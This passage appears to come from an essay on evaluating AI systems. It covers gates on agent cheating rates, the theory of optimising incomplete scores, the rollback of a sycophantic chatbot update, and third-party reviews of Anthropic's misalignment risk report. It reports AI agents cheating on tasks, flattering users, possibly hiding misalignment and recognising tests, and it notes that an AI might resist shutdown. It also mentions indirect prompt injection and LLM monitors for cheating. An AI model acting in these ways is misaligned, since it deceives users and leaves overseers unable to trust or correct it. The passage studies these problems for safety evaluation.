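GPT-6.2 Astra is best in every column, so any positive weights would put it first. Weights matter when models rank differently from one column to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. A company whose agents read many unfamiliar web pages might reasonably care more about that result than about cheating.

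Small differences between models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. This is narrow enough to distinguish it from Grok 4.7, which scored 50.9%, but only barely from Gemini 4 Neon.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the cheating rate to aim for is "very close to 0%", because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. If an agent has 100 independent chances a day and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, it will cheat at least once on 55% of days. At 4.1%, it will do so on 98% of days. These figures support a gate on cheating, since an agent's high average performance doesn't restore a file it deleted. They don't settle where the gate should be, because nobody knows how often such chances arise in real work.

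The cheating rate is also a proxy, and another test gives very different numbers. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, the lowest rate among the models it ranked, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The next lowest rate was 39%, and Gemini and Grok models cheated 75% and 78% of the time. The two tests use different tasks and may have covered different versions of Gemini and Grok. A 5% gate would pass Claude Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test and reject it on CheatBench, so a company should choose its threshold for a particular test and check that the test resembles its own work. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating effectively.

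### Two remedies from theory

A gate needs at least a rough measurement of the dimension it protects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies for incomplete scores. One is to stop the optimiser from changing the omitted dimensions, and the other is to keep changing what the score includes. Their proofs assume compactness and, roughly, diminishing returns and rising costs.

The first remedy keeps every omitted dimension at its current level. Their Proposition 2 shows that any gain in the score is then an equal gain in true value, provided the score values the measured dimensions correctly at those levels. Starting from (3, 3, 6, 6), the recommendation system can use its spare budget to reach (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), worth 19.5. It can't reach the best state, worth 20, because that requires lowering diversity and well-being slightly.

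The other remedy allows omitted dimensions to change, but people check the result at regular intervals and then stop the optimiser, keep the score or replace it. These checks don't guarantee any benefit. Between two checks, the optimiser might raise revenue slightly while destroying a great deal of diversity, and the score would still rise. Under Proposition 3, the safest plan in the worst case is therefore to switch the optimiser off immediately, for a gain of zero.

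Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a more useful result for an optimiser that lowers omitted dimensions only to free resources for measured ones. Small gains in the score then raise true value if the score covers the most sensitive dimensions, because resources move from less valuable uses to more valuable ones (Theorem 3). Proposition 4 extends this to repeated checks, where people find the dimensions that are now most sensitive and score those. True value keeps rising as long as the optimiser moves slowly enough between checks.

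This guarantee can stop holding before the system reaches the best state. In the recommendation system, the dimension with the lowest level is always the most sensitive. Suppose its designers score revenue and engagement quality, and the system lowers well-being but leaves diversity at 6. At (4.62, 4.62, 6, 4.62), three dimensions are equally sensitive, so no score with only two dimensions can guarantee further improvement. True value there is 19.86, slightly below the 20 at the best state.

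Combining the remedies closes the gap. In Proposition 5, the score covers the most and least sensitive dimensions, all the others stay fixed, and people choose again after each round. The recommendation system reaches the best state in four rounds:

| Dimensions scored | Dimensions held fixed | Resulting state (A, B, C, D) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | | (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 |
| A and C | B and D | (5.24, 3, 5.24, 6) | 19.49 |
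| B and D | A and C | (5.24, 4.74, 5.24, 4.74) | 19.97 |
| A and B | C and D | (5, 5, 5.24, 4.74) | 19.99 |
| C and D | A and B | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Two of these rounds score D, the well-being of the community, which the designers originally left out because it was extremely hard to measure. Neth's main objection is that if every dimension may need to enter the score at some point, people must be able to measure every dimension, and then they may not need an incomplete score at all. They must also know each dimension's sensitivity, which requires a measure of true value. Neth adds that people can hardly hold a dimension fixed if they can't measure it.

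This last point has exceptions, because people can sometimes protect a quality by limiting what the optimiser may change. If a coding assistant can edit only one function, every comment and name in the rest of the program stays as it was, including those whose value nobody has thought about. But the restriction doesn't protect the readability of the function itself, and it rules out edits that would improve the rest of the program. Changes to the function may also break code that depends on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that limiting an AI system's effects on a large and unknown set of dimensions will remain difficult.

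### Stopping when things seem to get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule called *chill optimization*. Under it, people optimise the best score they have, stop if things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better score. They need to be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure every dimension or know how good things are.

The rule can work even if people are slow to notice that true value is falling. When the recommendation system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) and gradually gives up diversity and well-being, true value rises from 18 to 20 and then falls. If the designers notice only after it has fallen by a full point, they stop at 19, which is better than where they started and much better than the 14.1 they would get by continuing. If the system starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), any optimisation lowers true value, and the rule only limits the loss.

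OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. It finished the launch on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The fault was common and easy to recognise, and OpenAI still had the previous version.

Other failures give less warning. Code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble until the team needs to change it a year later, and by then the assistant may have written most of the program. Neth also points out that things can get worse for unrelated reasons. If software becomes less reliable after a team adopts a coding assistant, the cause might be the assistant, a rushed deadline or the departure of two experienced programmers. Keeping some projects on the old version would help separate these explanations, since a deadline shared by every project should affect both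 groups.

Someone also has to be able to stop the process when the score fails. Neth notes that institutions may have legal or other reasons to continue with a failing score, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. Evaluators can prepare for the institutional problem by deciding in advance what evidence will be enough to stop and who has the authority to do so. Otherwise the people who see the decline may have to persuade a manager whose bonus depends on the score to stop.

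### The trouble with overall verdicts

Chill optimization and OpenAI's new launch policy both rely on people recognising that something is wrong. But holistic judgement is noisy; for example, maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written code that their projects had already merged.

Because of this noise, small declines are expensive to detect. Suppose reviewers accept a share $p_1$ of the old version's work and $p_2$ of the new version's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, evaluators need about this many verdicts on each version:

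$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% takes about 90 verdicts on each version, while detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes nearly 1,400. At 20 minutes per review, the second comparison would take over 900 hours across both versions. Evaluators can save time by letting automatic tests reject edits that plainly don't work, so that people review only those that pass. They can also spend more of the reviewers' time on work where a mistake would do the most damage.

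A *human baseline*, like the human-written edits that METR mixed in, shows how strict the reviewers are. For a new version of a chatbot, the old version can serve the same purpose. If testers say the old version feels wrong 10% of the time and the new one 40%, their objection is evidence of a problem with the new version. If both figures are 40%, the testers may just be hard to please. The comparison works best if the testers don't know which version they are using, because people who expect a change may imagine one. This *blinding* can fail when the two versions have recognisably different styles.

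Neither a baseline nor blinding stops people from preferring answers that please them. Users in OpenAI's trial could have enjoyed the flattery without knowing which version they had. A reviewer who reads someone else's conversation may judge it more soberly, because the flattery is aimed at another person. Evaluators can also ask users again after they have acted on the advice. That takes longer, and many users won't reply, but it comes closer to measuring the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI said it wanted to reward.

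Overall verdicts are also hard to appeal. A developer whose edit fails a test can run it and sometimes show that the test is faulty, but can't do much if a reviewer says the edit feels wrong. Written reasons help because other people can check them. If a reviewer writes that an edit crashes on an empty file, the developer can try an empty file. If the reason is that the code is confusing, a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict can try to explain what the code does.

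People don't always know why they dislike something, so the reason they write down may be wrong even when their verdict is right. OpenAI's testers complained about tone and style, and a company that changed only the model's wording in response might have kept the sycophancy. An objection may still be sound even if the reason given for it fails a test on new work, and a company that dismisses every objection it can't explain will repeat OpenAI's mistake.

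### Stating what nobody has checked

Some failures will remain outside evaluators' evidence, and people who rely on their decisions need to know where the gaps are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report also lists ways in which this assessment could be wrong. For example, models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or they might change suddenly as they get larger.

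Anthropic gives four arguments that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they provide separate evidence. For example, if each argument reduces the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, four independent arguments reduce them by a factor of 81. But the combined factor could be much closer to three if all four arguments depend on models behaving well in tests that the models recognise.

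METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A conclusion that depends on limited abilities may not hold for the next model, even if the safeguards and training stay the same.

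Jurkovic and colleagues also judged that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose evaluators would find low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. A finding of low risk then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Anyone who publishes a reassuring result should therefore estimate how likely the same result would have been if the problem existed.

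METR also discloses the review's limits. It describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. METR states that Anthropic removed nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusion. Readers can see from these disclosures that the main gap was in what the reviewers had access to.

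METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the opposite problem. METR reported a high level of access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

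Organisations that count misbehaviour can make similar statements about their detectors. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in records of AI agents' work. It tested this monitor on cheating that people had found, and describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If, for example, the monitor caught 80% of the known cases and flagged 2% of runs, all correctly, the true rate would be about 2.5%. This correction covers only cheating that resembles the known cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, and likewise presents its figures as what its current tool detected.

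The developer of the coding assistant could publish the same kind of statement with each release. It might report that people reviewed 300 randomly chosen edits without seeing the test results and found no deleted comments. That puts the rate below about 1% if the reviewers would have noticed every deletion. The statement should also list what the review left out. For example, the sample might contain no edits to database code, and nobody could know yet how easily other programmers could change the code a year later.
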